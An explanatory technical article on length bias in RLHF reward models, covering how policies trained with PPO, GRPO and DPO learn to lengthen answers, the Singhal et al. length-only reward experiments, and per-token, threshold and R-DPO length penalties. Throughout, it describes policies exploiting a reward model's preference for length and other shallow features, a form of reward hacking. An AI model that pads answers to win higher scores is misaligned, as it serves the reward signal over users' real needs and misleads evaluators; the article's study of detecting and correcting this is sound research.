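# Length penalties, length normalization and post-hoc calibration of reward scores in RLHF

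## How reward models come to favour long answers, and where the score can be corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce those judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Reward models have a well-known length bias. They often give longer responses higher scores even when those responses are no better, and language models trained against those scores become wordy. Developers can change the preference data or retrain the reward model, but it takes less work to leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores or the samples that go into training. Length penalties, length normalization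 and post-hoc calibration all take this second approach.

### From two answers to one number

The standard RLHF recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which produces the SFT model. Suppose someone asks that model how long to boil an egg, and it produces two answers. Answer A gives the times for a soft and a hard yolk in 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Answer B gives the same times but adds an introduction, a remark about cooking at altitude and an offer of further help, for a total of 120 tokens. A labeller reads both and picks B. The two answers and the labeller's choice form one preference pair, and a dataset holds tens of thousands of these pairs.

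The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r. To train it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that B beats A depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(B beats A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 1.7, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers B is 62%. The loss is then 0.47 if the labeller chose B and 0.97 if the labeller chose A. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss across all pairs.

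In the third stage the language model, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It maximizes the score minus a cost for drifting away from the SFT model:

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and β is the strength of the penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts the policy's expected score. The advantage is the response's score minus that prediction. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how much a single round can change their probabilities.

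Three other methods come up constantly.

- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It has no separate reward model, so a corrected score can reach it only if developers use that score to label the pairs.
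- Best-of-N involves no training at all. The model produces N responses and the one with the highest reward wins, which makes it a quick way to see what a reward model favours.

The KL penalty is less widely used than it was. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch it off, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have omitted it. Runs without the penalty have one fewer limit on drift, including drift in length.

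### How a mild lean becomes a strong one

Preference data favours longer answers only slightly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three datasets: human comparisons of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers from StackExchange ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a figure of 58% for data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection. Yet when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on their three datasets and scored eight responses to each prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

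This is partly because a correlation measures how closely scores track length, not how many points each token adds. If a Bradley-Terry model could use only length to fit the WebGPT pairs, the best fit would score the longer answer just 0.23 points higher (the logarithm of 0.557/0.443). The correlation would still be very high, because nothing else would affect the score. The actual WebGPT reward model was close to this case. It ranked 61.5% of test pairs correctly, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. This explanation fits RLCD less well, since the reward model there reached 80% accuracy and the correlation was still 0.67.

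Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap of every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward model had trouble learning from them. Large gaps belonged mostly to pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and the model's confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. A small number of easy, length-biased examples thus seem to have a disproportionate effect on the scores. Balancing the pairs by length did not reliably help. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

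Optimization then amplifies whatever slope the score has. For a reward r and penalty β, the policy that best solves the KL-penalized problem has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give as

policy(y | x) ∝ SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If a reward model adds 0.1 points for 100 extra tokens and β is 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' runs, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing the longer of two equally good answers by e^2.5, or about 12, when it is 100 tokens longer. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, and padding an answer is easier than making it more accurate. In the three settings, PPO raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230, from 203 to 257 and from 59 to 94. The smallest relative increase, from 203 to 257, was on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were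 already close to the length limit.

### Quality plus a function of length

Corrections to the score mostly rest on one assumption, that the reward splits into two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(length of y)

where q is quality and b is the bias. Anyone who knew b could subtract it and keep q. A per-token penalty takes b to be a straight line with slope α. Calibration methods estimate its shape from scored responses, and the shape need not be straight: Zhao and colleagues found that reward climbs with length among short responses, then flattens, and in some cases dips slightly for very long ones.

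Neither part is observable. In the egg example, B leads by 0.5 points and is 100 tokens longer. If the bias is 0.008 points per token, the extra length adds 0.8 points to B's score, and A is the better answer by 0.3. If the bias is 0.002, B is better by 0.3. Both cases fit the scores equally well, since any function of length can move from b to q without changing the sum. More preference data does not settle the matter. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many reward functions account for the same comparisons however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

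Some length is useful. A remark about altitude in a cooking answer is padding for a cook in Rotterdam but the most important line for one in La Paz. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize where it adds information. A correction that removes the whole association between reward and length therefore risks penalizing length that the reader wanted.

One way to measure length bias is to vary an answer's length while holding its quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often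 whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five reward models tested failed to do this, but in different directions. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, performed at chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually scored it above the wrong one once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalized the padding, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. For those models b slopes downwards, and a standard length penalty would make the bias worse.

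### What the optimizer reacts to

Two properties of rewards decide what a correction can do. Both follow from the formula for the best policy.

Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt does not change the optimal policy. The constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Bradley-Terry training also constrains only the differences between scores, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean. Only differences in length between responses to the same prompt therefore matter, so penalizing a response's length leads to the same policy as penalizing its length relative to the average for that prompt.

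The correlation between reward and length can depend heavily on how researchers compute it. The pooled correlation covers all responses together, so it also reflects differences between prompts. A request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for a date, and may draw higher scores too. The within-prompt correlation compares answers to the same question, as the optimizer does. In Fein and colleagues' tests, one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had a pooled correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark, although it penalized padding in the mathematics test. Within prompts, with 64 candidate answers each, the average size of the correlation across the five models was only 0.10, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of the 2023 reward models, even allowing for different prompts and models.

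Multiplying every reward by c changes the exponent to c·r/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling every reward at β = 0.04 is the same as training with β = 0.02, so the policy drifts further from the SFT model. A length correction can change the scale unintentionally. Subtracting a large length component usually narrows the spread of scores, which acts like a stronger KL penalty, so part of any shortening may come from the policy staying closer to the SFT model. GRPO in its usual form behaves differently because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common factor and widens a narrowed spread again.

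### Where a correction can enter

Developers can intervene at four points after the reward model is finished and before the policy's weights change. The most direct is the score itself, from which they can subtract a fixed amount per token or a fitted curve. They can also change the set of samples by dropping, truncating or replacing overlong responses. Singhal and colleagues replaced responses above a length threshold with others drawn at random from the same batch.

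The next place to correct for length is the advantage. A length term added after GRPO standardizes the rewards keeps a fixed weight, whereas one added before is divided by the standard deviation along with the rest of the reward. The last place is the loss, which sums per-token contributions. GRPO's usual loss divides each response's total by that response's length, so each token in a bad 1,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in an equally bad 100-token answer. Developers can change that divisor, or raise the KL coefficient β to keep response lengths closer to those of the starting policy.

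### Measuring the result

Most experiments measure the outcome by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's. The judge is usually another language model. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark of this type, has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability that the new model's answer is better.

Such judges also have a length bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the benchmark's baseline model to be concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for this, their length-controlled win rate applies the quality-plus-length idea to the judge. They fit a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's (with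 diminishing effect for large gaps), and how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. This changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment is no better than a reward correction at separating padding from useful detail, but it makes the win rate much harder to inflate by writing more.

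Singhal and colleagues worked before this measure existed. Their win rates come from simulated annotators on 500 test prompts per dataset and are not adjusted for length. They warn that the annotators may also favour long answers. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's gains in these win rates.

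## How much of RLHF's gain a length-only reward reproduces

The result comes from experiments that Singhal and colleagues published in October 2023, all on one small model, Meta's Llama-7B. They first split the reward that ordinary PPO gained into a part that came with longer answers and a part that did not. Then they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length and measured how much of the improvement remained.

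WebGPT supplied 19,600 human comparisons and Stack 100,000 pairs ranked by upvotes. RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs created without any judging. A language model wrote both answers in each pair and was instructed to make one unhelpful. PPO ran for 150 to 200 steps on each dataset with β = 0.04. The 12 simulated annotators came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that imitates human preferences by prompting OpenAI models.

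### Reward gained at equal length

PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 on WebGPT, 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD. Longer answers scored higher before PPO too, so some of this rise would have appeared even if the policy had only made the same kind of answer longer. To measure the rest, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs of the SFT model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. They took the difference in average reward between the two models in each bucket, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more outputs. This average is the non-length reward gain, and dividing it by the total rise gives the share that length does not explain.

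Suppose the SFT model writes 80 short answers that score 0 and 20 long ones that score 1, for an average reward of 0.2. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average reward has risen by 0.7, but only by 0.1 within each length group. The non-length share of the gain is therefore 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, and the rest comes from writing more long answers and fewer short ones.

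The share of reward gain not explained by longer outputs was 2.0% on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 and few length buckets held many outputs from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a higher β of 0.12, which kept the policy closer to its starting lengths. The shares were then 15.1%, 19.1% and 56.5%, respectively. Stack's was still by far the highest, probably in part because its answers had little room to grow.

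These percentages describe how the policy earned its reward, not whether its answers improved. The method also attributes to length the effect of everything that comes with it, including useful content. Two of the paper's sample outputs from WebGPT show that longer answers can differ widely in quality. One question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups, while the PPO policy picked iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why at length. Another asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO policy wrote a long paragraph concluding that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

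### Training on length alone

For the second experiment the reward was

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target length. The reward climbs in a straight line up to L and falls just as steeply beyond it. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. (The first version of the paper gives 200 for Stack, but a reward that peaks there would hardly have pushed answers from 203 tokens to 252, as happened.) On WebGPT, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 230-token answer scores 0.53, whatever the question was and whatever the answer says. The KL penalty stayed in place.

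The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

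Ordinary PPO's win rates were 8, 8 and 13 points above 50%, and length-only PPO's were 6, 9 and 14 points above. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the two rewards are too small to mean much. A reward model trained on up to 100,000 comparisons had no clear advantage over a formula that ignores the prompt.

The first version of the paper also compares length-only PPO directly with ordinary PPO. This shows a weakness in the length-only reward that comparing each policy only with the SFT model had hidden. Length-only PPO won 48% of the direct comparisons on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. On Stack the two policies wrote answers of almost the same length, so something other than length must explain the judges' preference for ordinary PPO. This fits the bucket analysis, in which over half of Stack's reward gain was unrelated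 to length.

The near-tie on WebGPT is harder to interpret because the evaluation cut every answer at 256 tokens. Ordinary PPO averaged 230 tokens, so many of its answers were probably cut off, and it may have lost some comparisons as a result. Length-only PPO did nearly as well with answers about half as long, which suggests that the extra 112 tokens helped very little, but truncation may explain part of that result. The RLCD result is easier to interpret because both policies averaged under 100 tokens.

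### Judge bias or better answers

Singhal and colleagues considered two explanations. The judges may favour long answers, which would inflate both policies' win rates. Or training towards a longer target may improve the answers, even though the reward doesn't measure quality.

The longest-of-eight control tests whether the judges cared only about length. It samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest, which adds length without any training. If length were all that mattered to the judges, this should have worked at least as well as length-only PPO. On WebGPT, its answers were longer than those of length-only PPO (141 tokens against 118), but they won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers, against 56% for length-only PPO. On RLCD, it roughly doubled answer length and won 52%, while length-only PPO won 64% with shorter answers. On Stack, however, the longest of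 eight won 57%, close to every trained policy, so either judge bias or the real usefulness of a fuller technical answer could account for nearly all of the gain.

The judges may still be biased towards length despite this control. The longest of eight samples will often be the one that rambled, and the bias could be hiding a real loss of quality. Dubois and colleagues' later test of concise and detailed prompts shows how strong such a bias can be. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward model that separates length from quality, warns that verbose, well-formatted but less helpful answers can fool human evaluators as well as language models. At most, the control supports the claim that judge bias alone does not produce the length-only result on WebGPT and RLCD.

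When the KL penalty was dropped from training with the length-only reward, answers on RLCD grew to 163 tokens, the longest of any policy in that setting, and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. On WebGPT it fell from 56% to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks easy ways of reaching the target length, such as repetition, because the SFT model would rarely write that way, so the policy ends up writing more descriptive text instead. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a related effect with a learned reward model on a summarization task. PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 produced 51-token summaries, which GPT-4 preferred in 58% of comparisons with those from a run without the penalty, which averaged 220 tokens. Some of that loss may be due to length itself, since summaries are supposed to be short.

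### What the policy could have learned

Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward that depends only on length multiplies the probability of every answer of a given length by the same factor, so the relative odds of two 120-token answers stay the same as in the SFT model. At the optimum, length-only PPO would therefore change only how long the answers are. Picking the longest of eight samples also leaves the relative odds of equally long answers unchanged. It is therefore surprising that on WebGPT and RLCD one of these procedures clearly beat the other with shorter answers.

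There are two possible explanations. PPO may have produced a better distribution of lengths, since picking the longest of eight selects an outlier for every prompt, whereas the target reward discourages answers that overshoot. Or PPO may have stopped well short of the optimum and learned something the reward didn't specify. The second explanation is plausible. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer earns 0.36 more than a 100-token one, so at β = 0.04 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by e^9, or about 8,000. The trained policy averaged only 118 tokens. PPO changes weights that all prompts share, and a general habit of explaining more may be the easiest way to add tokens while keeping KL divergence low. The published controls don't distinguish between the two explanations.

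Singhal and colleagues did not test whether a random reward would produce the same gains. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards for general instruction following. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 35.3, while a modern reward model raised it to 45.9. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 30.1 to 25.8 with random rewards. Optimization alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 2023 gains, although *BLEUBERI* used a different algorithm (GRPO) and newer models.

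In the same experiments, another simple reward, BLEU, rivaled a learned one. BLEU is a decades-old translation metric that counts the word sequences an answer shares with reference answers, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6 when trained with it. BLEU has an advantage over a length formula because the references contain information about what a good answer says.

Math benchmarks are scored by checking answers, so longer responses can't mislead a judge. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on a reward that ignored whether the answer was correct. It gave one point for correct formatting plus a length term that peaked at half the maximum length, a curved variant of the 2023 formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a reward that did check the answer. Across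 six models, the format-and-length reward produced 78% to 123% of the correctness reward's gain.

Much of this gain came from formatting. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format point alone reached 51.6%, so the length term added about five percentage points. The length term mattered more on Mistral-7B, where it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 31.8%. Xin and colleagues argue that the training brought out ability the model already had, because with 64 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model solved 94.0% of a standard set before training and 94.4% after. They expect little gain when the base model is weak.

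Something similar may have happened with Llama-7B, whose SFT version was perhaps more capable than its short answers showed. This is only an analogy, because intermediate steps often help less in a chat answer than in mathematics. The target also seems to matter. When Xin and colleagues supplemented the correctness reward with one that kept rising with length, 52.9% of answers were hitting the length limit by step 54, and accuracy fell sharply.

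### Where the 2023 result stops

The reward models in the original experiment were weak, which made it easier for a length formula to compete with them. The one for WebGPT was only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer, so PPO had not much besides length to learn from. To check whether scale would fix this, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the larger Llama-2 13B, but accuracy improved only marginally. They did not repeat the length-only PPO run at that size. They noted that companies with large private preference datasets might not have the same problem.

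DPO also lengthened the answers in all three settings, so the increase was not specific to PPO. Answers grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The link between reward and length depends heavily on the kind of preference being learned. All three datasets reward helpfulness. When Singhal and colleagues instead trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and PPO against that model did not make the answers longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless. The reward model was no more accurate, at 68%, and the policy's outputs eventually began to look odd, so the model seems to have had other shallow features that the policy could exploit. A length penalty would have favoured shorter answers, as the reward already did.

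### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun length-only PPO on a 2025 or 2026 model with length-controlled judging, which a real replication would require. The indirect evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that the share of RLHF's gain due to length has shrunk.

Reward models now capture more than a preference for length. On 889 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, Chang and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer agreed with the voters 65.1% of the time. Two reward models from the Skywork family agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, a lead of about 12 points. That is twice the lead on WebGPT in 2023, though the two datasets are not directly comparable. Length also predicted human votes better here than in any of the three older datasets, so a length-only reward might still perform fairly well.

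Reward still correlates with length. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model ranked the longest candidate first on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several methods for training length bias out of a reward model still left a correlation of 0.468. By contrast, Fein and colleagues found newer models that penalize padded solutions.

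Even those reward models may not keep a policy's answers short. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) reports that GRPO against a close variant of one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, lengthened answers significantly. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AlignBench, a chat benchmark, from 58.6 to 61.5, while its score on coding problems fell from 79.3 to 74.4.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the strongest contrary result. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that scales the reward down for longer answers raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. A language model judges this benchmark too and may have other stylistic biases, but a preference for length can hardly explain a 15.6-point gain when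 the average answer grew by only seven tokens.

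## Fixed per-token penalties and how they act on the policy

The simplest correction charges every response a fixed price per token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · len(y)

Here α is the penalty coefficient. The reward model scores the response as before, and the training code then subtracts the penalty. With α = 0.001, a 20-token sentence adds 0.02 to the penalty, so including it raises the penalized reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.02.

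### The effect on the optimal policy

Putting r′ in place of r in the formula for the best KL-penalized policy gives

policy(y | x) ∝ SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(−α · len(y) / β)

The first two factors describe the optimal policy without a penalty. The third multiplies a response's weight by exp(−α/β) for every token, which is about 0.975 when α = 0.001 and β = 0.04. This effect compounds, so an extra 100 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 points and cut the odds of the longer response to e^−2.5, or about 8%, of what they would have been without the penalty.

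This exactly offsets the bias in the earlier example, where a reward model added 0.1 points per 100 tokens and made the longer of two equally good answers 12 times as likely. If the reward model had added 0.2 points, half of the bias would have remained, and the longer answer would still have been 12 times as likely. If it had added 0.05, the penalty would have overcorrected, making the longer answer only 29% as likely as the shorter one.

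The tilt depends on the ratio α/β. Halving β to 0.02 squares the factor, so 100 extra tokens cut the odds to 0.7% of what they would be without the penalty. A value of α from another paper is therefore hard to interpret without that paper's β. With no KL penalty, the optimum is the response with the highest penalized reward, and any positive α favours the shorter of two responses whose rewards are equal before the penalty.

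At the optimum, the penalty only moves probability between lengths, as the length-only reward does. The size of the shift depends on how much the lengths vary. If the lengths of a policy's answers to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s without a penalty, the penalty lowers the average length by (α/β) · s². At the values above, that is 10 tokens if s is 20, but 250 tokens if s is 100. The same per-token penalty therefore shortens answers far more on open-ended prompts, where a reasonable answer could be short or long, than on narrow ones.

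In PPO, the value model learns to predict the length penalty along with the rest of the reward. The penalty therefore lowers a response's advantage only if the response is longer than expected for its prompt. Training also ends before the policy reaches the optimum, so these factors show the direction and relative strength of the penalty's effect but don't predict the final length.

### A penalty centred on a reference length

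Singhal and colleagues wrote their penalty in a form that looks different:

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

N is a reference length and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. Responses shorter than N get a bonus, and longer ones are penalized. The adjusted reward expands to R + σ − (σ/N) · len(y). The standalone σ is the same for every response in the batch, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy. The last term is a per-token penalty with α = σ/N.

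N therefore only sets the size of the per-token penalty and doesn't act as a target length, though it looks like one. A response half as long as N gains as much from losing a token as a response twice as long as N. Singhal and colleagues set N near the SFT model's average length: 50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack. For the same σ, the penalty per token was four times as large on RLCD as on Stack.

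These penalties are probably large. If σ were 0.5 on WebGPT, each token would lower the reward by 0.005 points. Going from 100 tokens to 230, as ordinary PPO did, would lower it by 0.65 points, offsetting most of the 0.82 that PPO gained there. Since almost none of that gain came without extra length, the penalized run would have had little reward left to gain. In the experiments, reward did not rise during training on either WebGPT or Stack. The RLCD run did converge, with answers averaging 72 tokens, compared with 94 for ordinary PPO and 59 for the SFT model.

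### Penalties that start at a threshold

Other penalties apply only when a response approaches or exceeds a length limit. DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning system, uses one whose formula appears in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. The penalty is zero until a buffer zone just below the limit, rises linearly across that zone, and then stays at its maximum. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a buffer of 200 and a maximum penalty of one point, a 700-token response loses nothing, a 900-token response loses half a point, and responses of 1,500 and 5,000 tokens both lose one point.

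Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.005 points inside the buffer and has no effect elsewhere. This discourages the policy from crossing the limit, but it doesn't stop a chat model from padding a 100-token answer to 700. A linear penalty has the opposite weakness, because it keeps favoring shorter answers when they are already down to 30 tokens. Applying a penalty only past a threshold doesn't guarantee stable training either. Singhal and colleagues also tried this and saw similar failures to converge. Stricter versions of their length constraints generally made convergence harder.

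### Tokens, characters and other units

*RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for training a model through repeated rounds of DPO, subtracts 0.001 points from the reward per character, or about 0.004 per token, since an English token averages roughly four characters. In a reinforcement learning run at β = 0.04, this penalty would cut the odds of a response with 100 extra tokens to about 0.005% of what they would be without it. A penalty of 0.001 per token would cut them to 8%.

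The recipe instead uses the penalty to select preference pairs for DPO. The policy samples several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new pair. With the penalty, a long answer that scores only slightly higher than a shorter one is no longer ranked first. The penalty cut the average length of answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark by 42%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score, which was not adjusted for length, fell from 29.1 to 22.1.

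*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* later used a penalty of 0.001 · len(y) as a comparison method in PPO. It cites the same recipe but doesn't state the unit of length. If len(y) counts tokens, the penalty was about a quarter as strong as the one it cites.

Some papers state the penalty in other units. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) divides the length L by the maximum allowed, L_max, so its α is the penalty for a response of maximum length. Lamparth and colleagues state their penalty per 100 tokens.

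| Source | Length charge as written | Price per token |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | σ · len/N | σ/N |
| *RLHF Workflow* | 0.001 per character | about 0.004 in English |
| *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* | α · L/L_max | α/L_max |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 4 or 8 per 100 tokens | 0.04 or 0.08 |

Even after conversion, each per-token penalty is in the units of its own reward model. One reward model's scores may spread much more widely than another's, so a penalty of 0.08 is not necessarily 20 times as strict as one of 0.004.

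### What changes in GRPO

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so the penalty enters through differences from the group's averages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the advantage for any additive length term. For a per-token penalty, response i gets

A_i = [(r_i − mean r) − α · (len_i − mean len)] / s′

where s′ is the standard deviation of the penalized rewards in the group:

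s′ = √(s_r² + α² · s_len² − 2α · cov(r, len))

Here s_r and s_len are the standard deviations of the original rewards and the lengths, and cov is their covariance. Length has the fixed weight α in the numerator, whether or not the responses differ in quality.

Suppose four responses to a prompt all get the same score and are 100, 150, 200 and 350 tokens long. Without a penalty, all four advantages would be zero and the prompt would provide no learning signal. With a penalty, the quality terms cancel and the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, so length alone determines which responses become more likely. The coefficient α cancels too, because it multiplies both the numerator and s′. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.00001 therefore give the same four advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations usually add to s′ to avoid dividing by zero.

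Such ties are common when a correct answer gets one point and a wrong one gets zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, training reinforces the shortest wrong ones. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, but near-ties have much the same effect. The length penalty varies more than the scores whenever α · s_len exceeds s_r. With the four lengths above and α = 0.001, this happens when the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.09 points.

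A good answer can also get a negative advantage when quality varies. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores only 1/16 of a point above the average. At α = 0.001, a correct answer therefore becomes less likely if it is more than 62.5 tokens longer than average. A smaller α raises that margin, and the margin is zero only when all 16 answers are correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* analyses the same conflict for its own penalty, which multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. In its experiments, additive penalties shortened responses quickly but lowered the task reward at every strength tried.

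Dividing by s′ also means that the penalty's per-token factor is no longer simply exp(−α/β). GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss after standardizing the rewards, so s′ divides the length penalty but not the KL term. If s′ were constant, the factor per token would be exp(−α / (β · s′)). With α = 0.001 and β = 0.04, 100 extra tokens would multiply the odds by 0.007 on a prompt where s′ is 0.5, but by 0.29 where it is 2. In practice, s′ tends to shrink as a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, so the same α and β penalize length more strongly later in training.

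Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at β = 0.02 and a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell only from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 at the highest setting. If rewards were not standardized and the policy had reached its optimum, each extra token at that setting would multiply a response's odds by e^−4, or 0.018, and the policy would produce the shortest replies it could. Standardization can explain only part of why the drop was so small. Even if it divided rewards by an s′ of 10 points, the factor would be 0.67 per token, which would make an answer 20 tokens longer about 3,000 times less likely. The policy was very likely still far from its optimum after 600 steps.

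### The same penalty inside DPO

DPO has no reward to subtract from, so the penalty has to go into its loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a version called R-DPO. They start from the optimal policy for r − α · len and solve for r:

r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y | x) / SFT(y | x)) + α · len(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

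They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The prompt term is the same for both answers and cancels. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( m + α · (len(y_w) − len(y_l)) )

m = β · log(policy(y_w | x) / SFT(y_w | x)) − β · log(policy(y_l | x) / SFT(y_l | x))

Without the α term, this is ordinary DPO. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term is positive, which treats length as already accounting for part of the preference and leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. The positive sign is therefore correct, though it can look wrong at first.

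At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so m is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01 and answers that differ by 100 tokens, R-DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

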